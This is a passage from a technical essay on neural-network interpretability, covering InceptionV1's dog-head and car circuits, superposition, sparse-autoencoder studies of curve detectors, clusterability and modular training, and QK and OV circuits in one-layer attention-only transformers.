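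InceptionV1 learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, which includes about a hundred breeds of dog, and it has many neurons for parts of dogs. Neuron 4b:409 appears to detect dog heads, but photographs alone don't rule out other explanations. Olah asked in his 2020 talk how anyone could know that it wasn't a snout detector with a large field of view, or a detector for a kind of fur found only on heads. Feature visualization produced a snout, eyes and fur arranged like a head, which supports the dog-head label. Artificial test images are harder to make for such neurons than for curve detectors, because they require something like a 3D model of a dog, but the weights are no harder to read.

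In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. The pathways run through three layers, inhibiting each other at each step, and then meet in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. The researchers call this pattern "unioning over cases".

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect of the inhibition. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let

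L = ReLU(l − 0.8r), R = ReLU(r − 0.8l), U = L + R,

where L and R are the two pathways and U is the neuron that unites them. A left-facing head might give l = 1 and, because the two views have much in common, r = 0.3. Then L = 0.76, R = 0 and U = 0.76, so the inhibition has removed the false evidence for a right-facing head. If l and r are both 1, L and R fall to 0.2 each and U is only 0.4. The uniting neuron therefore responds best when exactly one of the two cases is present, which is why Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to the logical operation XOR (exclusive or).

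The grids of weights add spatial detail. In neurons that detect a head together with a neck, the head excites the neuron only on the correct side. Where the two orientations are combined, the positive weights for each extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts end up at the same point. A much cruder solution could have worked, such as a neuron that detects eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, and the team was somewhat surprised that training had found this one. Besides the two pathways, the circuit includes more direct connections from parts of the head to the later head detectors.

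If this account is right, removing part of one pathway should harm the network's performance on animals facing that way. In his talk, Olah reported that when the team removed the right-facing head-and-neck detector, the network misclassified animals facing right. Unlike the evidence from the hand-written curve network, this result comes from changing InceptionV1 itself. Olah stated it in one line, without an error rate. Removing any useful neuron might cause some mistakes, so to show that the detector specifically handles right-facing animals, the team would also need to show that the network still classified left-facing animals correctly.

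### A car feature spread over dog neurons

In mixed4c, neuron 4c:447 detects cars. Its inputs include three neurons in the previous layer (4b:237, 4b:373 and 4b:491), and its weights make it respond to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. So far the circuit is as easy to read as the one for dog heads.

Olah and colleagues found that in the next layer, mixed4d, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, among them 4d:241, 4d:277 and 4d:417, rather than building a more refined car neuron. Neuron 4c:447 had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing doesn't come from an inability to separate them. The researchers concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". They called the phenomenon superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs don't appear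 together, a later layer can still distinguish them.

As an invented example, suppose one neuron, n₁, detects long-haired dogs, another, n₂, detects short-haired dogs, and a car makes both fire. The two neurons then represent three features. In the next layer, a neuron for long-haired dogs computes ReLU(n₁ − n₂), and a neuron for cars computes ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1).

| In the image | n₁ | n₂ | Later neuron for long-haired dogs | Later neuron for cars |
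|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-haired dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Short-haired dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both kinds of dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The later neurons respond correctly in the first three cases. In the last case, they can't distinguish two dogs in the same place from a car. If two dogs rarely appear in the same place in the training photographs, the network loses little accuracy by sharing the neurons.

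The arrangement can mislead someone reading the weights, though. The weight from n₂ to the later neuron for long-haired dogs is −1. A reader who has labelled n₂ "short-haired dog" will conclude that the two kinds of dog inhibit each other, much as the left-facing and right-facing heads do. This is true, but the same weight also keeps the later neuron from firing for cars, and a reader who doesn't know that n₂ responds to cars would miss this.

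The weights into a mixed neuron are easier to interpret than the weights out of it. Because 4c:447 detects only cars, a positive weight from it to a dog neuron in mixed4d means that cars also excite the dog neuron. This is how the weights could reveal the spread of the car feature. A weight out of the dog neuron gives the effect of one unit of its activation on a later neuron, and the effect is the same whether a dog or a car caused the activation. To find out which of the two the later neuron uses, a reader has to compare several weights. For example, if the later neuron has positive weights from all the neurons that carry the car feature, it probably detects cars. But the reader must already know which neurons carry the feature, and there may be no pure neuron like 4c:447 to identify them.

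### A neuron for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs

The neuron mentioned earlier that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs is 4e:55, one layer further on. Feature visualization produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that the neuron responds to each of these separately rather than to some subtle property they all share.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues say that researchers can still describe each case in which such a neuron fires and reason about its circuits to some extent. If an earlier neuron detects only whiskers, for example, its positive weight to 4e:55 presumably helps detect cat faces. But suppose 4e:55 has a weight of 0.5 to a later neuron. If a cat's leg, a cat's face and a car each activated 4e:55 equally, they would all contribute the same amount to the later neuron, so the reader can't assign the 0.5 to one of them.

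It is also hard to recognize a polysemantic neuron from its weights alone. The neuron that unites left-facing and right-facing dog heads has positive weights from two groups of inputs, just as a neuron for cats and cars might. Olah and colleagues count the dog-head neuron as a single feature because both cases are views of the same thing, whereas cats and cars are unrelated. The reader needs knowledge of the world, in addition to the weights, to make this judgement.

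In 2020, Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons a major challenge that significantly limited their ability to reason about networks. They hoped it might be possible to "unfold" a network by rewriting each polysemantic neuron as several pure features, or to train networks that don't form such neurons at all. They did not yet have a method for either. Researchers working on disentangling representations were studying essentially the same problem, but they mostly looked for features they already knew about, in models that generate images.

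Reading neuron by neuron was already difficult in the layers before those with dogs and cars. *An Overview of Early Vision* sorts the first 1,056 neurons of InceptionV1 into families, some of which the researchers thought were real categories and others only convenient groupings. They had studied a few of these neurons in great detail and others for only a few minutes. Many neurons in mixed3b, the layer with the curve detectors, had no simple description. Some seemed to be early steps toward detectors for animal body parts but still responded to many other things.

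The figures from Olah's talk suggest how quickly coverage fell. If the team understood 80 percent of these 1,056 neurons, that is about 850 of the roughly 3,000 it understood in the whole network. The other 2,150 or so would be about a quarter of the neurons in the later layers. These numbers are rough, and the shortfall must partly reflect how much time the team had spent on each layer, so they can't show how much of it was due to polysemantic neurons. In the same talk, Olah asked whether there might be "hidden features" that nobody ever sees because they are always small parts of many neurons.

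### The missing curve detectors

Four years later, Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found features of this kind in the very family that the team had studied most closely. Gorton used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. For a vector of activations x, the autoencoder looks for

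x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. There can be more directions than neurons. During training, the autoencoder pays a penalty for the total activation of its features, which encourages it to explain each input with only a few.

Gorton trained autoencoders on the first five layers, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as the number of neurons. Each autoencoder was trained on 5 billion activation vectors from ImageNet photographs, taken from ten positions in each image. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often. In mixed3b, the autoencoder covered only the branch with five-by-five grids, where most of the curve detectors are.

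Gorton tested the resulting features with the same drawn curves that the OpenAI team had used on the neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations that fell in gaps between those of the neurons. Gorton doesn't say how many of these new detectors there were in total.

Neuron 3b:359, one of those that partly fill these gaps by responding to two orientations, turned out to be made up mainly of three features. Two of them each detect a single curve, and the third detects both. Gorton suspected that this double feature was an error of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty. The double feature became weaker and the two single features became stronger. This fits the suspicion, but it also means that the answer depends on the penalty the researcher chooses, and nothing in the network determines the right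 value.

Other neurons split similarly. A boundary detector that responded more strongly to fur on one side became a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. A neuron in the second layer that the OpenAI team could not classify became several features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. Gorton calls the study a very early report and presents these as examples, but does not systematically measure how many neurons split cleanly.

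The autoencoders probably missed some features too. Gorton had expected each feature to stay within one branch of a layer, but later experiments on all of mixed3b showed that many features extend across branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the five-by-five branch had only about 80 percent of its positive weight there. The curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so this problem should affect them less than most features.

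The new detectors Gorton found are consistent with the earlier account, in which the network builds curves from lines and smaller curves. But that account described ten neurons, and the layer evidently represents curves at more orientations than those ten prefer. A neuron that looked like an odd detector for two curves was carrying parts of two ordinary curve detectors. Anyone who traced a later circle detector back to only the ten curve neurons would have missed some of its input, and might have dismissed the weights from 3b:359 as noise. Gorton tested how the new features respond but not how the network builds them. In principle, a researcher could read their weights the same way. The glossary to *Zoom In* defines the weight between two mixtures of neurons as n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where n₁ and n₂ are the two directions and W is the matrix of weights between the layers.

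### One continuous curve feature

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that the curve neurons and Gorton's features are both fragments of one continuous feature, and questions whether it makes sense to count curve detectors at all. (Nick Cammarata, who had sorted the curve photographs by hand for the OpenAI team, co-wrote the paper.) Orientation varies smoothly around a circle, which a single direction can't represent, so an ordinary sparse autoencoder has to cut the circle into slices and use a separate feature for each. The researchers instead grouped directions into blocks and required that only a few blocks be active at once, while letting the activations vary freely within a block.

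A single block remained active for curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve turned through an angle θ, the researchers recorded the block's contribution to the activations and split it into waves:

m(θ) = Σ (aₖ cos kθ + bₖ sin kθ).

The wave with k = 1 completes one cycle per full turn and accounts for 59 percent of the variance. The wave with k = 2 repeats after half a turn and accounts for 18 percent, and the third adds 12 percent. Because the second wave has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, the paper uses it to explain why certain families of curve neurons respond in the same way to both. Enough waves can fit any periodic pattern, so the paper also compares the result with a random baseline, and the block's variance was far from random.

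If this picture is right, the number of missing curve detectors depends on how finely the autoencoder divides the circle, and a larger dictionary would probably find more. The picture also fits the symmetry in the weights, where the grid of weights between two curve detectors depends mainly on the angle between them. The ten neurons still matter, because the ReLU acts on each of them separately and a block describes a layer's activations without explaining how the weights produce them. A complete account of the circuit would need both the neurons and the block.

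Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to the deeper layers, where the original team had the most trouble. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained them on mixed4a to mixed4e, with dictionaries sixteen times the size of the layer and at most 32 features active at a time. In one example, two mixed4b features, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right, lead to a single feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which leads to features for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs in mixed4d. The first step looks much like the union of left-facing and right-facing dog heads that Olah and colleagues found among single neurons.

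The study gives a few such examples but doesn't measure how typical they are. Bozoukov describes connecting features in neighbouring layers by removing the activation vector most closely related to a feature and finding which vector in the next layer changes most. This shows that one feature affects another on the images tested, but it bypasses the weights, which the original team had set out to read.

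## Clusterability: looking for modules in the pattern of connections

The OpenAI team had to read InceptionV1 one neuron at a time. A network would be easier to study if its neurons divided into groups with strong internal connections and weak external ones, because researchers could then study each group separately. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) looks for such groups using only the weights. It calls a network clusterable to the extent that its neurons divide this way. This definition ignores what the neurons represent, so a program can apply it to a network that nobody has begun to interpret. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether the groups do anything a person would recognize.

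### Turning a network into a graph

The researchers represent each neuron as a node and each weight as an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value. Weights of −3 and 3 therefore give edges of equal strength, and biases don't appear. In a convolutional network, each channel is a node, and the strength of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights between them.

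To score a division of the graph into k clusters X₁, …, Xₖ, they use the normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ).

Here W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total strength of the edges leading out of cluster i. A neuron's degree is the total strength of its edges, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the degrees of the neurons in cluster i.

Suppose one layer contains neurons a and c and the next contains b and d, with edges a–b of strength 5, b–c of strength 1 and c–d of strength 5. The degrees of a, b, c and d are 5, 6, 6 and 5. The natural split, {a, b} and {c, d}, cuts only the edge of strength 1. Each cluster has volume 11, so the n-cut is 1/11 + 1/11 = 2/11, or about 0.18. The split {a, c} and {b, d} separates the two layers and cuts every edge, so the n-cut is 11/11 + 11/11 = 2, the highest possible value for two clusters.

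Dividing by volume keeps trivial splits from scoring well. If a fifth neuron, e, connects only to d, with an edge of weight 0.5, then separating e from the rest cuts less weight than the natural split. But all of e's edge weight leaves its cluster, so e contributes 0.5/0.5 = 1 to the n-cut, and the total is 1.02. The natural split, with e in d's cluster, scores 0.17.

Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters, k, gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leads outside it. In the four-neuron graph, this average is 9 percent for the natural split and 100 percent for the split by layers.

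No known algorithm can quickly find the lowest n-cut in every large graph, so the researchers approximate it with spectral clustering. Let A be the matrix of edge strengths and D a diagonal matrix of the neurons' degrees. The algorithm computes the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A), and takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per neuron, so together they give every neuron k coordinates, and strongly connected neurons tend to have similar coordinates. The k-means algorithm then groups neurons whose coordinates are close together.

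For the four neurons, the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is (1, 1, 1, 1), which doesn't distinguish them. The next is (6, 5, −5, −6), with eigenvalue 1/6. It puts a and b close together on one side of zero and c and d on the other, so k-means finds the natural split.

### How clusterable trained networks are

Filan and colleagues began with MLPs, here meaning whole networks with four fully connected hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The networks learned to classify images of either handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The team trained five networks in each condition and divided each network into 12 clusters. They measured the n-cut before and after pruning, which gradually set 90 percent of the weights to zero. They chose pruning because pressure to minimize connections plausibly causes modularity in biological systems.

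The team compared the trained networks with two baselines. The first was a set of randomly initialized MLPs, which had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. The second was 50 copies of each trained network, with the weights shuffled within each layer. A clustering algorithm can find some structure in any uneven set of weights, wherever the large weights lie. If a trained network has a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies, the difference must come from how training arranged the weights.

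The table gives average n-cuts from Filan and colleagues and, in brackets, the share of edge weight leaving the average cluster. Each ImageNet row describes a single network trained by other researchers.

| Network and training | Trained network | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| MLP on MNIST | 10.02 (83.5%) | 10.17 (84.7%) |
| MLP on MNIST, pruned | 8.88 (74.0%) | 9.18 (76.5%) |
| MLP on MNIST, dropout and pruned | 8.35 (69.6%) | 9.25 (77.1%) |
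| Small convolutional network on MNIST, pruned | 10.46 (87.2%) | 10.03 (83.6%) |
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, dropout and pruned | 6.34 (52.8%) | 7.98 (66.5%) |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 4.13 (34.4%) | 4.19 (34.9%) |
| Inception-V3 on ImageNet | 2.91 (24.2%) | 2.94 (24.5%) |

Each of the fifteen MLPs behind the first three rows scored lower than all of its shuffled copies. Dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, made the difference larger. The team's earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes this as surprising, because dropout should encourage a neuron to draw on many inputs rather than a few. Accuracy on MNIST stayed at about 98 percent in every condition.

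The differences are statistically clear but small. The highest possible n-cut for 12 clusters is 12. Randomly assigning the neurons to 12 groups of equal volume would give an n-cut of about 11, because each edge would have an 11 in 12 chance of joining two different groups. The most clusterable MLPs in the table scored 8.35, so about 70 percent of the average cluster's edge weight still led outside it. A researcher who studied such a cluster in isolation would miss most of its connections. The 2020 paper, which used four clusters, describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

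In the ImageNet networks, the effect is highly significant statistically but very small. ResNet-50 scored lower than all 100 of its shuffled copies, by dozens of standard deviations, but the share of weight leaving the average cluster differed by only half a percentage point. Nearly all of its clusterability survives shuffling, so it comes from the architecture and the general distribution of the weights. Filan and colleagues suggest that Inception-V3's low n-cut reflects its modular architecture. Depth may also contribute, since an algorithm can cut a deep network into groups of consecutive layers with few edges between them. These groups would be stages of processing rather than modules that work side by side.

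Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) avoid this effect of depth in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* by measuring one weight matrix at a time. Their score, C, is the sum of the squared weights inside clusters divided by the sum of all squared weights, so higher values mean cleaner clusters. In the four-neuron example, C is 50/51, or 0.98, for the natural split. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their highest reported C for two clusters is about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. They call the clusters "highly enmeshed" and report similar results for Pythia-70m, a small language model.

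The shuffled baseline can also be misleading. MLPs trained on MNIST with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, had an n-cut of 10.06 after pruning, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72. The copies may have scored so low because a few small groups of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest, rather than because training had made the original networks far less modular than chance. Filan and colleagues found that such groups had produced n-cuts near zero in some networks trained with a related penalty, and they retrained those networks.

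Some of the clusterability comes from learning. When the team trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning they scored about the same as their shuffled copies (9.34 against 9.33). With only 3,000 images, the networks trained without dropout memorized the set, and all ten scored lower than every shuffled copy (8.75 against 9.15 on average).

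The researchers suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they put two digits side by side in one image and asked for the last digit of their sum, so that a network could process each half separately before combining them. The control images showed two examples of the same digit. After pruning, the n-cuts for the addition task were 0.72 below those of the shuffled copies, compared with 0.11 for the control. With clothing instead of digits, the contrast was much weaker, and the networks on the addition task had higher n-cuts in absolute terms than the control networks. Contrary to another prediction, networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines were no more clusterable than networks trained on the lines alone.

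### Whether the clusters do distinct jobs

Strongly connected neurons do not necessarily perform a distinct function as a group. The 2020 paper tested whether they do by disabling ("lesioning") the part of a cluster within one layer and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from disabling random sets of the same number of neurons. In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, some of these parts clearly mattered, but many were very small or changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The paper also states that it provides "almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'".

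*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) developed this into two automated tests. A group of neurons is important if disabling it harms accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond to related features of the input. The tests also examined each cluster one layer at a time, comparing it with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. The cluster's percentile in this comparison, p, is low if the cluster is unusually important or coherent. The average of −log p over all clusters summarizes the network, and would be about 0.98 for random groups.

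For importance, the clusters found from weights across the whole network scored 2.13 for MLPs on MNIST and 2.54 for a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, so unusually many of them were important. The typical cluster in VGG-16 was more important than a random set of neurons. In ResNet18 and in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the typical cluster was less important than a random set, even though both networks had more highly important clusters than chance would predict. Clustering can therefore help a researcher find some groups worth studying, but most of the groups it returns may not be worth studying.

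To test coherence, Hod and colleagues used feature visualization to create an image that excited a whole cluster as strongly as possible. Such images generally had a stronger effect on the real clusters than on random ones, though the difference was only about 12 percent for a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. One weakness of this measure is that it adds up the absolute values of the neurons' pre-ReLU activations, so an image that strongly inhibits half the cluster counts as much as one that excites all of it. Neurons in the same cluster also tend to have strong weights from the same earlier neurons, so some shared response is expected whether or not they share a function.

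The clusters did not correspond to the categories the networks had learned. If one cluster handled trucks, disabling it should reduce accuracy on trucks much more than on other categories. The researchers found almost no sign of this, and in several networks, disabling a cluster reduced accuracy more evenly across categories than disabling a random group did. The clusters could still specialize in something other than whole categories, such as texture. But the tests can't identify what a cluster does, and Hod and colleagues recommend them only for finding groups that deserve closer study.

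### Groups that the architecture separates

The groups are much easier to recognize where the architecture limits the connections. A branch is a sequence of layers that receives no input from parallel layers until they rejoin. AlexNet's first layers were split into two branches so that it could run on two processors. Its developers noticed that black-and-white Gabor filters had formed in one branch and colour detectors in the other. Voss, Olah and colleagues (2021) report in *Branch Specialization* that the same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, and in other architectures whose first layers have two branches.

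They found sharper examples in the deeper layers of InceptionV1, most of which have four branches. In mixed3a, the branch with five-by-five grids has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons but contains all nine that distinguish black and white from colour. In mixed3b, the corresponding branch has 96 of 480 neurons and contains all 30 that relate to curves, including those for circles and spirals. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the chance of all 30 ending up in that branch would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. This somewhat overstates the case, because the researchers presumably noticed the pattern before computing its probability. Grid size can't be the whole explanation, since both branches use five-by-five grids but one specializes in colour and the other in curves.

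The paper proposes a feedback loop during training. If the early part of a branch happens to form a few line detectors, the later part can most easily build curve detectors, which makes more line detectors useful in the early part. The researchers did not test this intuition directly.

"Branch Specialization" tested whether the groups found in branches would exist without them. It took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of a version of InceptionV1 with no branches there, replaced them with their absolute values, and factored the resulting matrix to find the main patterns in which neurons connect to which. The largest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the next seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. Neurons of these kinds therefore tend to connect to different neurons in the next layer even when nothing in the architecture keeps them apart.

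This supports the idea behind clusterability, but the evidence comes from the layers closest to the input. In AlexNet's later layers, where the branches are also larger, the paper describes dozens of small clusters and says it is hard to be sure they aren't noise. The researchers could also interpret the groups only because they already knew what the individual neurons detected, which is information a clustering program doesn't have. Even the InceptionV1 branches are less separate than they look, since Gorton later found that many features extend across the branches of mixed3b.

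### Training networks to be modular

Ordinary training may produce only weak clusters. To strengthen them, Filan and colleagues tried a regularizer, a term added to the training objective, that penalizes the small eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian. In the four-neuron graph, the second eigenvalue is w/(5 + w), where w is the strength of the middle edge. Reducing w from 1 to 0.1 makes the graph easier to split and lowers the eigenvalue from about 0.17 to 0.02, so penalizing the eigenvalue favors graphs that split easily.

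Doubling all the weights into a ReLU network's hidden neuron, along with its bias, and halving all the weights out of it can change the network's n-cut without changing its output. To keep the regularizer from lowering the n-cut through such rescaling alone, the researchers rescaled each neuron's weights after every training step. They tested the regularizer on small MLPs that classified digits reduced to seven by seven pixels. With pruning, it lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, but test accuracy also fell from 93.4 to 89.6 percent, a larger drop than the paper's phrase "little accuracy is lost" suggests. Without pruning, accuracy held up, but the regularized networks had higher n-cuts than their shuffled copies (8.93 against 8.14).

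A simpler method worked better. Before training, the team gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags. They then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. Training then proceeded as usual. On MNIST, pruned MLPs that started this way reached an n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88, with essentially the same accuracy. A milder version had little effect on convolutional networks.

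*Seeing is Believing* (2023) introduces another approach, brain-inspired modular training, which penalizes long connections between neurons. The penalty encourages neurons that work together to lie close together, and the method produced visibly modular networks on many simple tasks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends this kind of penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to make decisions from rewards.

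Golechha and colleagues added their score C to the training objective. They divided each layer's neurons into four arbitrary groups of equal size and rewarded the network for keeping its weights inside the groups. A one-layer transformer trained this way learned modular addition perfectly, and every component became completely clusterable. They also fine-tuned language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma families with the same reward.

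To test whether the groups did different tasks, the researchers ran the networks with only one group switched on, which shows whether that group is sufficient for a task, and then with only that group switched off, which shows whether it is necessary. In a modular network trained on CIFAR-10, one group seemed to be a module for trucks, since it was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing them. The groups in an ordinary network also specialized in categories. In Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry problems, the groups hardly specialized in either the modular or the ordinary version, and the ordinary version performed better.

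Modular training made circuits smaller for CIFAR-10, so a researcher tracing how the network recognizes one category has fewer parts to search. This helps, but it does not produce a network whose parts a person can name. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), was more optimistic, reporting that their method found groups with "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". They withdrew it in 2025, explaining that some of their interpretations had been incorrect and that the techniques did not scale well.

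### Why the clusters might be so weak

The graph may represent the network poorly. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish positive associations from negative ones. We can only infer that discarding signs hides modules, but the dog-head circuit shows how it could. Its two pathways inhibit each other, and since the graph treats strong inhibition like strong excitation, it would tend to put both in one cluster. The graph also treats connections from neurons that rarely fire the same as any others. Adding information about activations doesn't seem to solve the problem. Hod and colleagues also built graphs from correlations between neurons' activations, and the clusters did about as well on their tests as those from weights. But these graphs used squared correlations, which also discard signs, so the effect of signs remains untested.

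Ordinary training may also do nothing to favour modules. *Seeing is Believing* conjectures that artificial networks are less modular than brains because swapping neurons within a layer changes neither the training loss nor the usual regularizers. In a brain, a long connection uses more resources than a short one, but connections in an ordinary network have no length. This symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because swapping neurons doesn't change the n-cut either, so a network could still form clean clusters. But the tagged MLPs lend some support to the broader idea that ordinary training doesn't favour modules. They were much more clusterable than ordinary MLPs and just as accurate, so the digit task didn't require tangled connections, and ordinary training had simply failed to remove them. Gemma performed worse after modular training, which suggests that separation may hurt performance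 in larger models.

Superposition is a third possible explanation for weak clusters, though none of these papers proposes it. Golechha and colleagues mention superposition only as an obstacle to interpreting large models. If a polysemantic neuron helps detect both dogs and cars, with half its edge weight leading to each group of neurons, then half its edge weight will cross a boundary whichever group it joins. A network could therefore contain otherwise separate circuits for dogs and cars and still have a high n-cut, because the circuits share neurons.

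Researchers could test this by building the graph from features instead of neurons and seeing whether the n-cut falls. It might not fall far, because even a pure curve detector feeds several kinds of later detector, and a partition that puts each unit in a single cluster has to cut some of those connections.

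## One-layer attention-only transformers: QK and OV circuits as tables of tokens

A clustering program can group neurons without information about what they represent, but someone still has to work out what each group does. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic analyzed language models in which nobody has to name the units, because the weights can serve as tables that connect one token to another. They first had to simplify the transformer considerably.

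### What the researchers left out

The largest change was to remove the MLP layers. The researchers had made little progress with them, and wanted to study attention heads by themselves because InceptionV1 has nothing like them. Removing the MLP layers also makes the algebra much easier, because weights can be multiplied together without ignoring a nonlinearity between them, as was necessary for InceptionV1's expanded weights. The main remaining nonlinearity is the softmax that determines how much each head attends to each position.

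The other simplifications matter less. The equations can leave out biases without losing generality, because an extra dimension that always has the value one can replace them. Layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before a layer uses it, is harder to leave out. Part of it is linear and merges into the neighbouring weights, but it also divides each vector by a number that depends on that vector. In a one-layer model, the vector that reaches the attention layer depends only on the token, so the researchers could normalize every token's embedding in advance.

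The models typically had 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, giving a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They added position information just before computing queries and keys, so it affected where a head attended but never entered the residual stream.

### A model with no layers

The simplest transformer has only an embedding and an unembedding. Let t be a vector with 50,000 entries, all zero except for a one in the place of the present token. The embedding matrix W_E turns t into 768 numbers, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns those into 50,000 scores, called logits, one for each possible next token:

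T(t) = W_U W_E t.

A softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total, so only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If "Obama" follows "Barack" 16 times as often as "said" does, their ideal logits differ by ln 16, or about 2.8.

Nothing in this model moves information between positions, so it can only predict each token from the one before it. It does best when W_U W_E approximates the log-probabilities of bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens). The fit can't be exact in general, because the product has rank at most 768 and a full bigram table has 50,000 rows.

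Despite its name, the unembedding is not the inverse of the embedding. If it were, the model would predict that every token repeats itself. The product W_U W_E also appears in the equations of larger transformers, where it mostly represents bigrams that the rest of the model doesn't capture, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama", which doesn't follow from any general rule of grammar.

### Separating where a head attends from what it moves

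An attention head has four weight matrices. Its value matrix, W_V, turns the vector xⱼ at each position j into a value vector of 64 numbers, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ. The head then takes a weighted average of these vectors,

rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. The output matrix, W_O, turns rᵢ back into 768 numbers, which the head adds to the residual stream at position i. Putting the steps together gives

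h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ.

The attention pattern A mixes positions, while W_O W_V acts on the vector at each position separately, so the two can be applied in either order. Elhage and colleagues express this by writing the head as A ⊗ W_O W_V. The product W_OV = W_O W_V determines what the head writes once it attends to a position, regardless of why it attends there.

The query and key matrices determine the attention pattern A. Position i has a query, W_Q xᵢ, and every position j has a key, W_K xⱼ. Their dot product is the attention score:

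sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K.

For each position i, a softmax over the present and earlier positions turns the scores into shares that add up to one.

Software keeps the four matrices separate because computing with the products would be extremely slow, but the products are more useful for reading the weights. Queries and keys, like the residual stream, have no privileged basis, so a single entry of W_Q means very little. Rotating queries and keys together changes W_Q and W_K but leaves W_QK the same.

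In standard descriptions, a transformer joins the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. This is the same as running each head independently and adding the outputs, because the matrix can be cut into 12 blocks, one for each head. Researchers can therefore analyze one head at a time without approximation.

### Path expansion

In a one-layer model, the vector that reaches the unembedding is the token's own embedding plus the outputs of the heads. Multiplying out the brackets turns this sequence of layers into a sum, much as (1 + a + b)c becomes c + ac + bc. The logits at position i are

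W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U Wʰ_OV W_E) tⱼ,

where h runs over the heads. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term follows one route through the model from tokens to logits. The direct path, W_U W_E, is the zero-layer model again, and each head adds one more term. The attention scores can also be written in terms of tokens:

sʰᵢⱼ = tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ Wʰ_QK W_E) tⱼ.

Each head can be written as two tables, each with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the attention score from the current token (the destination) to an earlier token (the source). The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, gives the change in each possible next token's logit when the head attends fully to a given source token.

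These tables need no further contextualizing, because each entry relates two tokens, and anyone can look up the text a token represents. A researcher can also compute the tables without running the model on any text.

To justify treating the two circuits separately, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice on the same text. The first run records the attention patterns, which depend only on the QK circuits. The second run reuses those patterns, and with the patterns fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. The model as a whole isn't linear, because different text would produce different patterns.

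### Skip-trigrams

One entry from each table together form a skip-trigram, a pattern of three tokens with a gap after the first. If A appeared earlier and the current token is B, the head changes the probability that C comes next. The QK circuit links A and B, and the OV circuit links A and C.

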